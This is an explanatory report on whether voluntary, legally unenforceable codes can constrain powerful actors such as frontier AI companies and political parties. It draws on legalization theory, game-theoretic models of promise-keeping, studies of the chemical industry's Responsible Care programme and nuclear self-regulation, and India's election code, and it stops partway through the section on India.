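# Can voluntary codes without legal force constrain powerful actors in AI?

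## What is a voluntary code, and what would it mean for one to constrain anybody?

A voluntary code is a published set of promises that anyone may refuse, break or abandon without legal penalty. Its signatories can be companies, political parties or governments, as long as they have accepted it publicly. Diplomats have long used such non-binding agreements in security and environmental policy. Since 2023, companies and governments have also used them to respond to new risks from artificial intelligence.

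One such code is the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, which twenty technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. MeriTalk's *Tech Companies Vow to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X among them. The signatories were mainly concerned about deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered audio, images or video of things that did not happen. The text of the accord, Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), commits them to "seeking to appropriately address" deceptive AI election content that they detect on their platforms. If a platform detects a fake recording of a candidate a week before the vote and leaves it up because dealing with it isn't worth the trouble, what happens to the platform?

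The accord on election deepfakes contains no penalty for a platform that responds inadequately and no complaints procedure, and it gives nobody the job of deciding whether a response was appropriate. Engadget's *Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others agree to combat election-related deepfakes* pointed out the vague language and the lack of binding enforcement when the companies signed. Journalists can still embarrass the platform, and a legislator can cite the episode as a reason for a statute. Whether such pressure changes what a powerful company does is a factual question, but it is hard to answer without defining the terms carefully.

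### Between a promise and a law

Voluntary codes and law are better treated as points on a scale than as opposites. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed a scale with three dimensions, each a matter of degree and able to vary without the others. It was designed with treaties in mind, but it works just as well for a company's promises.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the actor. It ranges from an unconditional treaty duty to an explicit denial of any intent to be bound, with many options in between. The UN climate convention, for example, requires states to act, but only after considering their own development priorities, and the International Monetary Fund's articles ask members merely to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. A state harmed by a breach can bring legal claims and seek legal remedies if the agreement was binding,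 but can only protest on moral grounds and apply political pressure if it was not. Abbott and colleagues did not claim to know how much legal obligation changes behaviour when no court can enforce the treaty. They noted only that states word their agreements with great care, which suggests that states think it has some effect.

Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. The least precise rules are so general that nobody can determine whether a given act complies. A more precise rule does not always restrain people more. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who would normally do 50 miles per hour and who understand "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. A sign telling them to drive slowly brings them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 changes nothing. Abbott and colleagues still expected vagueness to weaken most rules, because it invites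 self-interested interpretation. The danger is greatest where there are few outside interpreters, because the actors a rule governs then interpret it themselves.

Delegation is the authority the parties give a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. A vague rule can be powerful if a strong court enforces it. The Sherman Antitrust Act prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade" in very general terms, and American judges have spent more than a century working out what that covers. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a cold-war agreement on European security, was moderately precise, but its drafters made it explicitly non-binding and delegated little authority.

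The 2024 elections accord scores low on all three. Its signatories called it a "voluntary framework" and qualified their promises with words like "seeking" and "as appropriate". The Munich Security Conference describes its role as convener, and in practice it has coordinated the signatories and organised events.

A newer agreement shows that a code can rate low on one dimension and higher on another. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) signed an accord with President Trump. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top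 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it rates zero on the scale of legal obligation. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The September text set no dates. The companies later agreed on some with a White House task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These deadlines increased precision but left obligation unchanged. Delegation is harder to score, because an auditor will examine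 the controls but has no deadline for finishing, and the White House has announced no means of enforcing the auditor's findings.

Co-regulation is an arrangement between a voluntary code and binding law, in which industry helps write a code and a public authority can act on failures under a law. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003) defined it more narrowly. Under that definition, the legislature first sets the objectives in a legislative act and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies or trade unions, with reaching them. Those parties may then settle the practical arrangements by voluntary agreement, the Commission checks the agreement against the law, and the original act sets out what happens if somebody fails to comply. This report also uses the term for cases where the code comes first and a law is added behind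 it later.

The 2003 agreement separately defines self-regulation as companies or associations adopting guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". The Commission still reserved the option of proposing a law if they failed to follow those guidelines. This is a regulatory threat, meaning the prospect that lawmakers will impose rules if voluntary conduct disappoints them. The Biden administration did something similar in the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which announced eight promises by seven companies and said the administration would pursue legislation.

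The 2003 text ruled out co-regulation and self-regulation where fundamental rights or important political options were at stake. Read strictly, this would have excluded voluntary codes on political speech. A new agreement replaced the 2003 text in 2016, and by 2018 the EU had a voluntary code on disinformation.

### Reporting, compliance and effect

This scale classifies rules by kind, without measuring whether anyone obeys them. Abbott and colleagues separated the two deliberately, because a definition of law that included obedience would make it impossible to ask whether law increases obedience. Three questions about a signatory are also easy to confuse and need to be kept separate.

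A signatory to a voluntary code self-reports when it gives its own account of how it kept its promises. It complies when it does what the code says, whatever the reason. The code has an effect when the signatory acts differently from how it would have acted without the code.

Suppose a video site called Larkfield has for years removed deepfakes within two days of a complaint. It signs a code that allows three days and keeps removing them in two. Its published report shows a perfect record, and an outside auditor confirms every figure. Larkfield has complied fully and reported honestly, but the code hasn't changed how it handles deepfakes. Now suppose a rival that takes ten days, and would have gone on taking ten, signs the same code, hires staff and gets down to four. The rival misses the deadline every time and would rank below Larkfield on compliance, but the code has led it to remove each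 deepfake six days sooner.

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, argues that high compliance with a treaty may be a sign of low effectiveness. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so nearly perfect compliance was little evidence that the treaties constrained anyone. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data and may have substantially exceeded its quotas, so even the compliance record was partly a product of false reporting. Compliance can also be accidental. After the Soviet collapse, factories in the successor states closed and pollution fell, which put several governments in perfect compliance with environmental treaties they had done nothing to carry out.

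Another reason to distrust a good compliance record is that signatories choose what to sign, and may choose commitments that are easy to keep. In the 1990s, some scholars observed that states mostly kept their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and inferred that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, responded with the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she does not consider that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn.

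Downs and colleagues proposed a measure of difficulty for treaties, which they called depth of cooperation. It is the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because states gain little by cheating. A deep agreement might not survive with so little enforcement.

Codes for AI companies seem vulnerable to this problem because the companies help write them. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the September 2026 accord in some form, or had promised them before. The signatories of the 2024 elections accord agreed to "continue to build upon" existing efforts. This doesn't prove bad faith, and writing down existing good practice may be useful for other reasons. But compliance with such a code would be weak evidence of its effect.

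The effect of a code is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a signatory would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggested using either the state of affairs at signing or a projection of the trend before it as a stand-in, but admitted that both were crude. They are probably cruder still for AI, because the products change so fast. Comparing conduct before and after signing can also understate or overstate the effect. If a company keeps a moderation team that it would have disbanded without the code, the comparison shows no change even though the code had an effect. An observer would also wrongly attribute to the code a doubling of the team that the company had already planned for commercial reasons.

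An independent audit, meaning a check by someone outside the signatory's control who can see non-public evidence, would settle many questions about compliance. It would have caught the Soviet whalers. It would not have shown whether honest whalers were catching fewer whales than they otherwise would have. That requires evidence of what signatories would have done without the code, such as internal documents, the behaviour of similar firms that did not sign, or a change in behaviour soon after signing that nothing else explains well.

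A code constrains an actor when the actor does something it would rather not do, or gives up something it wanted, and would have chosen otherwise without the code. Reports and compliance records are evidence, of varying quality, of whether a code has done this.

### Ways out

An actor that finds a code inconvenient has six ways of avoiding it.

- Refusing to sign: the actor never makes the promise and so has nothing to break.
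- Vague wording: the drafters leave the promise so loose that almost any conduct satisfies it.
- Silence: the signatory publishes nothing that would let an outsider tell whether it kept its word.
- Partial performance: the signatory does the cheap parts of what it promised and lets the expensive parts slide.
- Rewriting the promise: the signatory swaps a commitment for a weaker one before the original starts to hurt.
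- Leaving: the signatory withdraws from the code.

A signatory that does only part of what it promised has breached the code, and so has one that stays silent when the code includes a promise to report. The other kinds of failure involve no broken promise, so counting broken promises will miss most of the ways a code can fail.

Binding treaties also have exits, through reservations that states attach when they join or through escape clauses, but these exits tend to come with conditions. Many treaties require a period of notice before withdrawal, and under the European Convention on Human Rights a court supervises the use of the emergency exceptions. The 1963 test ban treaty allows a state to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues point out that even this clause, which leaves the judgement to the state, was an attempt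 to limit what might have looked like an unconditional right to withdraw. The 2024 elections accord has no withdrawal clause, and had little need for one, because the companies committed themselves only "through 2024".

### Powerful actors

Any signatory can use these exits, but some risk less than others by doing so. Here, an actor counts as powerful if customers and governments depend on it, it knows more about its own conduct than its overseers do, and it can shape the rules that apply to it.

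The large AI companies fit the description. Their spending on data centres and equipment has accelerated the American economy and lifted the stock market, according to Rugaber and colleagues. That gives any government a reason to hesitate before punishing them. Duball reports that Trump described the gap in knowledge after the September meeting, saying it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". The companies also help shape the rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the industry leaders had drafted a list of principles, according to Scribner and colleagues.

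Political parties and states also fit this description. A party supplies the people who hold public office, it alone knows what its campaign staff have commissioned, and its members of parliament write the election law. A government, like the Soviet whalers, knows more about its own conduct than any foreign inspector does, and no treaty binds it without its consent. Raustiala observes that states use this power to build a wide margin of error into the rules, so that they can be sure of complying.

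The agreements in the table below differ in how much they rely on the signatory's word. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. The June 2026 entry is an executive order that invites developers to show their models to the government before release. It gives officials no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

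| Date | Regime | Signatories | Subject | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various years | Voluntary election codes | Political parties | Conduct of campaigns, including the use of deepfakes | Varies by code |
| 2018; stronger version 2022; under EU law from 2025 | EU disinformation code | Online platforms, advertising firms, fact-checkers and others | Disinformation online | At first mainly the signatories, through self-reports; from 2025 also outside auditors and the European Commission for the largest platforms |
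| July 2023 to July 2024 | 2023 White House commitments | 16 companies, starting with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Safety, security and trust in AI | No designated checker of compliance; outside experts do part of the security testing |
| February 2024 | 2024 elections accord | 20 technology companies at signing, later 27 | Deceptive AI content in elections | Nobody; the Munich Security Conference convenes |
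| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Frontier AI developers | Publishing safety frameworks | Mainly the developers themselves |
| June 2026 | Early-access framework under a US executive order | Developers that choose to take part | Government access to new models up to 30 days before release | National security agencies examine the models but cannot block a launch |
| September 2026; deadlines added December 2026 | 2026 White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its own board |

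## Why would a powerful actor keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

A company that breaks an unenforceable promise may still lose customers, staff and the goodwill of legislators. Suppose it gains g by breaking the promise, and loses L if outsiders catch it, which happens with probability p. A company that cares only about money will keep the promise if its expected loss, pL, is at least g.

A hypothetical AI developer, Calder, has promised to spend six weeks testing each new model for dangerous abilities before release. Skipping the tests would get its next model to market before a rival's, which is worth $200 million. If outsiders found out, cancelled contracts and political trouble would cost Calder $400 million. With a 0.3 chance of discovery, the expected loss is $120 million, which is less than the gain, so Calder skips the tests. An independent audit that raised the chance to 0.6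 would raise the expected loss to $240 million, and Calder would run the tests.

Power lowers L. If Calder's customers have built their own products around its models, and the government relies on it for defence work, fewer customers will leave. Suppose this reduces L to $300 million. Even with the audit, the expected loss is now only $180 million, so Calder goes back to skipping the tests. If L fell to $150 million, the penalty would be smaller than the gain from skipping the tests, and Calder would skip them even if an audit were certain to catch it.

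Vague wording and secrecy both lower p. Only Calder's own staff know how long the tests ran, and the company can cite security or trade secrets as reasons not to publish the records.

In the model, Calder can also keep its promise without the promise having affected its decision. Customers would probably be angry about a rushed model even if Calder had never promised anything. Suppose, with the original L of $400 million and the audit, that their anger accounts for $300 million of the loss and the broken promise for the other $100 million. Without the promise, Calder's expected loss from skipping the tests would be $180 million, which is less than the gain, so it would skip them. The promise raises the expected loss to $240 million, which is more than the gain, so Calder runs them. The promise therefore changes the decision although it supplies only a quarter of the penalty. But it does so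 only when skipping the tests is worth between $180 million and $240 million. If skipping were worth $100 million, for example, Calder would run the tests even without a promise, and at $300 million it would skip them either way.

Some evidence suggests that firms do reason like this. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that held certificates for international management standards. All had formally accepted the rules, but they chose how far to follow them based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers.

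Monitoring costs money, though, and outsiders may stop doing it. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a mathematical model of AI developers and their users, treats trust as a decision to check less often. When checking is expensive, developers can shift more and more risk onto users. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models investigations of developers by journalists and other commentators as a possible form of "soft" regulation. Both papers are theoretical, so they can explain why p might be low but don't measure it for any real company.

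### Dealing with the same people again

Calder will release more than one model, and it will face the same customers and officials each time. Game theory has a standard condition for when repeated dealings are enough to keep a selfish player honest. Let c be what Calder earns per round while it keeps its promise and others trust it, d what it earns in the one round when it cheats and they still trust it, and x what it earns in every round after they stop trusting it. The weight on the future is a number between 0 and 1 for how much Calder values the next round's earnings compared with this round's. At a weight of 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now.

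If trust never returns once lost, Calder should keep its promise as long as that weight, w, is at least (d − c)/(d − x). Keeping the promise earns c in every round, which is worth c/(1 − w) in total. Cheating earns d once and x in every later round, which is worth d + wx/(1 − w). The first total is at least as large as the second exactly when w meets the condition.

With invented values of 6 for c, 10 for d and 2 for x, the condition requires a weight of at least 0.5. If Calder is so powerful that it would still earn 5 per round after losing everyone's trust, the required weight rises to 0.8. A race between companies makes promises even harder to sustain. A developer that expects the next model or two to decide who dominates the market has little reason to care about later rounds, and d, its payoff from breaking the promise, may also be enormous.

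The condition assumes that the others notice the cheating. Buyers often can't, because there are some goods whose quality they can't judge even after using them. Economists call these credence goods. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* models this problem for environmentally friendly products over two periods. In the model, a firm may clean up its production to earn a green reputation, but an explicit agreement is also needed to set up procedures for checking on it. Safety testing of AI models seems to raise the same problem, since a user can tell whether a chatbot writes good code but not how long its maker spent testing it for safety.

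### Clubs

Companies can also give themselves more to lose from breaking a promise by making it together. The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski describe voluntary programmes as clubs. Members take on the burden of following the club's rules, and in return they share a benefit that non-members can't have, usually the club's good reputation. If membership is worth $100 million to Calder and the club would expel it for skipping the tests, then L for the powerful version of Calder would rise from $300 million back to $400 million, and the audit would work again.

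This depends on the benefit being exclusive, which it often isn't. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, noted that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. She found that codes had emerged only in industries that citizens and governments regarded as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Firms in such industries share a bad reputation, and each benefits if the others behave better.

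A club that doesn't check on its members may also attract the wrong ones. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes two dangers economists would expect: firms with poor records may join to hide among better ones, and members may adopt the rules on paper but skip the work. Either way, the club serves as a "smoke screen" by making firms look alike to outsiders who would otherwise have put pressure on the worst of them. The club could punish or expel such members, but competition law often limits how far rival companies may go in punishing one another.

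### The threat of a law

Another reason for restraint is fear of legislation. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli modelled polluters that join a voluntary agreement because they face a threat of legislation. They continued this work in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Suppose, for example, that a bill would cost Calder $500 million and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The expected cost is $200 million, so Calder should be willing to accept any voluntary measure that costs less and stops the bill.

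The threat therefore limits what a firm will offer, and powerful firms can lower that limit. If Calder's lobbyists cut the chance of the bill passing to 10 per cent, the most Calder will offer falls to $50 million. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) presents a model in which political contests help determine both the threat and the chance that lawmakers carry it out. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that some voluntary agreements are weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made environmental taxes impossible. In such cases, a voluntary code would be a sign that there was no serious threat behind it.

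*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) tests the idea on data. In its model, citizens must spend time and money to organise and get a law passed, so firms can head them off by cleaning up just enough that the effort no longer seems worthwhile. The paper uses membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and finds that firms reduced their toxic releases where membership had grown. This supports the theory, but conservationists can also complain directly to a plant's managers or stop buying from the firm. Some of the reduction may have come from this pressure rather than fear of a law.

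Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, pointed out that when a threat applies to a whole industry, each firm is tempted to let its rivals bear the cost of averting it. Suppose a law would cost each of five developers $500 million, and it will pass unless at least three of them restrain themselves, at a cost of $150 million each. If three others are already doing so, Calder, one of the five, can do nothing and still avoid the law. If only two are, Calder's restraint decides whether the law passes, so it should pay $150 million to save $500 million. Three firms may therefore bear the whole cost while the other two avoid the law without changing anything.

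The threat of legislation also has to last. A firm that signed a code to stop a bill has much less reason to keep to the code once the bill has failed, unless legislators can credibly revive it. Some governments try to maintain the threat, as the EU did over disinformation.

### A model of the AI race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) applied some of these ideas to AI developers. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most.

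In one model, two developers race over many rounds to build a dominant AI product. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignores them and moves s times as fast. The developers share a modest income along the way, and the first to finish wins a very large prize, or half of it in a tie. But if the winner has ignored the precautions, a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned.

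When the prize is much larger than everything else, two reckless developers are better off than two careful ones if the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, because they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only if no disaster occurs. An individual developer is tempted to be reckless at much higher risks. Suppose its opponent is equally likely to be careful or reckless. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful opponent and nothing against a reckless one, while a reckless developer gets the whole prize against a careful opponent and half against a reckless one. If no disaster occurs, the reckless developer therefore gets three times as much on average, and gets it s times as fast, so the population drifts towards recklessness whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3s).

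Han and colleagues mostly set s at 1.5, which puts the two thresholds at about 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, the developers do best by taking the risk. Above 78 per cent, they learn to be careful without any help. In between, they would both earn more if both were careful, but they end up reckless.

Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree, before the race, to take precautions. The agreement stands only if both accept. If one agrees and then cheats, an outside institution can slow it down, or the other developer can do so at the loss of some of its own speed. A developer that refuses to commit faces no penalty.

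In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy was to commit, keep the commitment, punish cheats and race recklessly against anyone who refused to commit. Refusing then brought no advantage, because refusers never raced against a careful opponent. At low risk, developers that openly refused did best. Han and colleagues consider this better than punishing all risk-taking, which also suppresses risks worth taking. In the middle range, commitments reduced recklessness most clearly where punishment was fairly weak, though weak punishment also allowed some cheats to survive.

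In the model by Han and colleagues, developers choose whether to sign a commitment, but one that breaks it afterwards loses speed in the race. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could ensure compliance. They also assume that the other side can see whether a developer took its precautions. In terms of the first model, they assume a high p and a substantial L. The paper is therefore better evidence for letting firms choose whether to accept enforceable rules than for relying on rules that nobody enforces.

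The model also leaves out the public. A disaster destroys the winner's earnings but harms nobody else, so a risk of almost one in three can count as acceptable to everyone. Including bystanders' losses would shrink the range in which recklessness is collectively desirable, and might eliminate it. The model has only two developers, so neither can rely on many others to show restraint. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more players but leave commitments among larger groups to future work. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such research, adds that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all arms races, although AI development may not always follow that pattern.

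### What happened in the chemical industry

Economists have spent more than twenty years studying Responsible Care, a voluntary programme of the American chemical industry. No comparable body of evidence exists for AI companies. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

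The programme's six codes contained more than a hundred management practices but didn't cover the results firms achieved. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox observe that a company could satisfy this by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never removed one by the time King and Lenox were writing.

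King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. American plants must report their toxic emissions to a federal register. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as the smoke-screen theory would predict. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

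The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms and plants. They also noted that members might look dirtier simply because they reported their emissions more carefully. Total emissions in the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of its effect.

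The companies in Responsible Care also chose to join it. A firm that found it unusually hard to cut pollution might have joined to get help or deflect criticism, and would have improved slowly whether or not it joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for factors that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect pollution at a particular plant. For instance, if Dow Chemical is under local pressure to clean up a factory in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and joining also makes its Louisiana factory a member. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't affect the Louisiana factory in any other way.

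A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing several years of progress. The exact figure is less certain than it looks, because an earlier version of the research found no statistically significant average effect. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* used a sample of 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. Neither version found the reduction that the programme had promised.

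The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both methods showed a reduction.

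The simple model suggests that the difference arises because an explosion is hard to hide and does expensive damage to the company's own plant, so p is high and the company gains little by neglecting the rules. Steady emissions are much harder for the public to notice, and they mostly harm other people. A code that spreads good practice can help companies avoid accidents they already want to avoid, even if it can't make them spend money on reducing emissions.

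Critics usually recommended outside verification. In 2002, the industry was already answering them by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party checks, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Responsible Care required members to obtain third-party certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

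This is compatible with the example of Calder, where an audit doubled p and turned a breach into compliance, because an auditor can only find breaches of what the code requires. If the code requires a management system, a plant can have an excellent system, pass the audit and go on polluting. Raising p also makes little difference if not much happens to a company that fails. The effect of the audits that AI developers promised in September 2026 will likewise depend on what the auditors check and what a company would lose if they found a problem.

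### Watching and threatening

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that were covered by the Clean Air Act and had publicly committed to regulating themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 to examine which facilities kept this commitment. Facilities were more likely to keep it when regulators held them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and significantly less likely if they had a history of breaking the rules.

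This fits the model, since surveillance raises p. But Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. A theory based purely on expected losses would predict the opposite. Short and Toffel argue that some organisations regulate themselves because they think it is right, and that heavy-handed enforcement can undermine this motivation. The result may also partly reflect who signs, since a company that makes a promise while a regulator is threatening it may want only to make the threat go away.

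This suggests that, for voluntary codes, constant inspection may do more good than an ultimatum, but not that governments can do without penalties. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, and the companies that most need to change are the least likely to keep their word.

### The nuclear exception

Supporters of self-regulation often point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American power companies founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox compared his account with their own findings on Responsible Care and noticed several differences.

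The nuclear industry had few companies, which made it harder for any of them to leave the work to others. Government regulation had reduced competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear that a rival would undercut it. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, INPO passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

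INPO had a high p because it assessed its members' plants itself. L could be as large as the income lost when a reactor closed, and reduced competition kept g low. Responsible Care had none of these advantages. But the nuclear companies had not volunteered in the same sense as a company that signs an AI accord, because a plant that ignored INPO risked a visit from an agency with the legal power to close it.

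Rees may well be right that INPO succeeded, but nobody can separate its effect from other causes as neatly as economists can for the chemical plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in other concentrated industries almost all firms tend to adopt self-regulation at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the companies had just seen what an accident could do to their business.

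Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that it has few companies and one company's disaster could damage them all. Otherwise it is closer to the chemical industry, or worse, because its companies compete fiercely and no agency backs their promises with the power that the nuclear commission had. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of ways to govern AI systems after their release, adds that an industry body can bind its members but not a company that stays outside, or someone who modifies a freely downloadable model. It also argues that companies that write their own standards can't serve as the independent authority that would make outsiders believe their reports.

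Insurance might give AI companies a reason to keep their promises. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require frontier AI developers to carry insurance. If the companies insured one another through a common pool, the insurer could become the central body for self-regulation, with government approval protecting it from competition law. The companies might even profit by avoiding an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. This could stop firms from leaving the work of self-regulation to their rivals, but only by making participation compulsory.

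### What voluntary codes are good for

Voluntary codes still have advantages, including speed. The companies that signed the elections accord in February 2024 could apply it to elections a few months later. Few legislatures could have drafted a statute, passed it and brought it into force in that time.

Codes are also flexible. Segerson and Miceli note that voluntary agreements can reduce compliance costs by letting firms choose how to meet a goal, and can reduce administrative costs too. A law that prescribes a safety test may force companies to keep running it after researchers have found a better one. But flexibility also has a drawback. Responsible Care let its members move at their own pace, so it was hard for anyone to say that a member was moving too slowly.

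A code can also spread good ideas that companies have overlooked. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow on a project that cut toxic emissions by 37 per cent and saved $5.6 million a year. It then approached 65 other companies about similar projects, and none accepted, according to the Cato Institute's *Green firms bearing gifts*. Companies evidently don't always take up improvements that would pay for themselves. An association that holds regular meetings and expects members to report progress may persuade some of them to try such improvements.

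Perhaps the strongest argument for voluntary codes is that they let people try rules out before making them compulsory. Han and colleagues cite the old problem that nobody can predict the effects of a new technology well until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to change. A legislature may write the wrong rules if it acts early, or find that the industry has become too powerful to regulate if it waits. A voluntary code lets companies and officials learn which tests work and what they cost before the law is settled, though they will learn much less if the signatories keep the results to themselves.

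If Lyon is right that governments sometimes turn to voluntary agreements because opponents have blocked anything stronger, then the fairest comparison for a weak code may be with no rule at all, rather than with a good law. But a code can also make a law less likely if legislators come to believe that the industry has already dealt with the problem.

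## Do political parties keep voluntary election codes?

Political parties were signing codes of conduct decades before AI companies were. Each party has a reason to accept limits on its campaigning as long as its rivals accept them too. A party would like to smear its opponents while they hold back, but if every party smears, the attacks largely cancel out and voters may come to distrust all of them.

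Rival parties also monitor each other more closely than outsiders monitor chemical plants. Speeches and posters have to be public to win votes, and an opponent who spots a breach of the code gains by publicising it. In the model of the company Calder, the chance of discovery, p, would be close to 1 for anything a party does under its own name, but much lower for what its members post from anonymous accounts.

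Penalties for breaking these codes can come too late to deter parties. Suppose a fake video wins a party two percentage points ten days before an election, and a ruling on the video takes a month. By then, the party may already be running the government. Fear of the next election doesn't help much, because that election may be five years away. So a penalty has to come during the campaign or be severe enough to worry a government in office.

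### India's Model Code of Conduct

The best-documented voluntary election code began in the Indian state of Kerala before its 1960 election. The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs the country's elections, later extended it nationwide. The code limits how parties and candidates may campaign and bars ministers from using public money and staff to win votes.

In 1990, an official committee proposed putting the most important provisions of India's election code into statute, including those on government funds for party advertising. The Centre for Public Impact's *India's electoral reform* recounts that nobody acted on the proposal and the code stayed voluntary. Much of the code's present authority comes from T.N. Seshan, who became chief election commissioner that December, and M.S. Gill, who took over in 1996.

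The Election Commission of India calls its Model Code of Conduct a framework "without legal backing in strict sense" (*ECI states position on enforcement of MCC during first month*, 2024). But a party can't easily opt out, because the Commission applies the code to every party and candidate from the day it announces an election, which in 2024 was 16 March.

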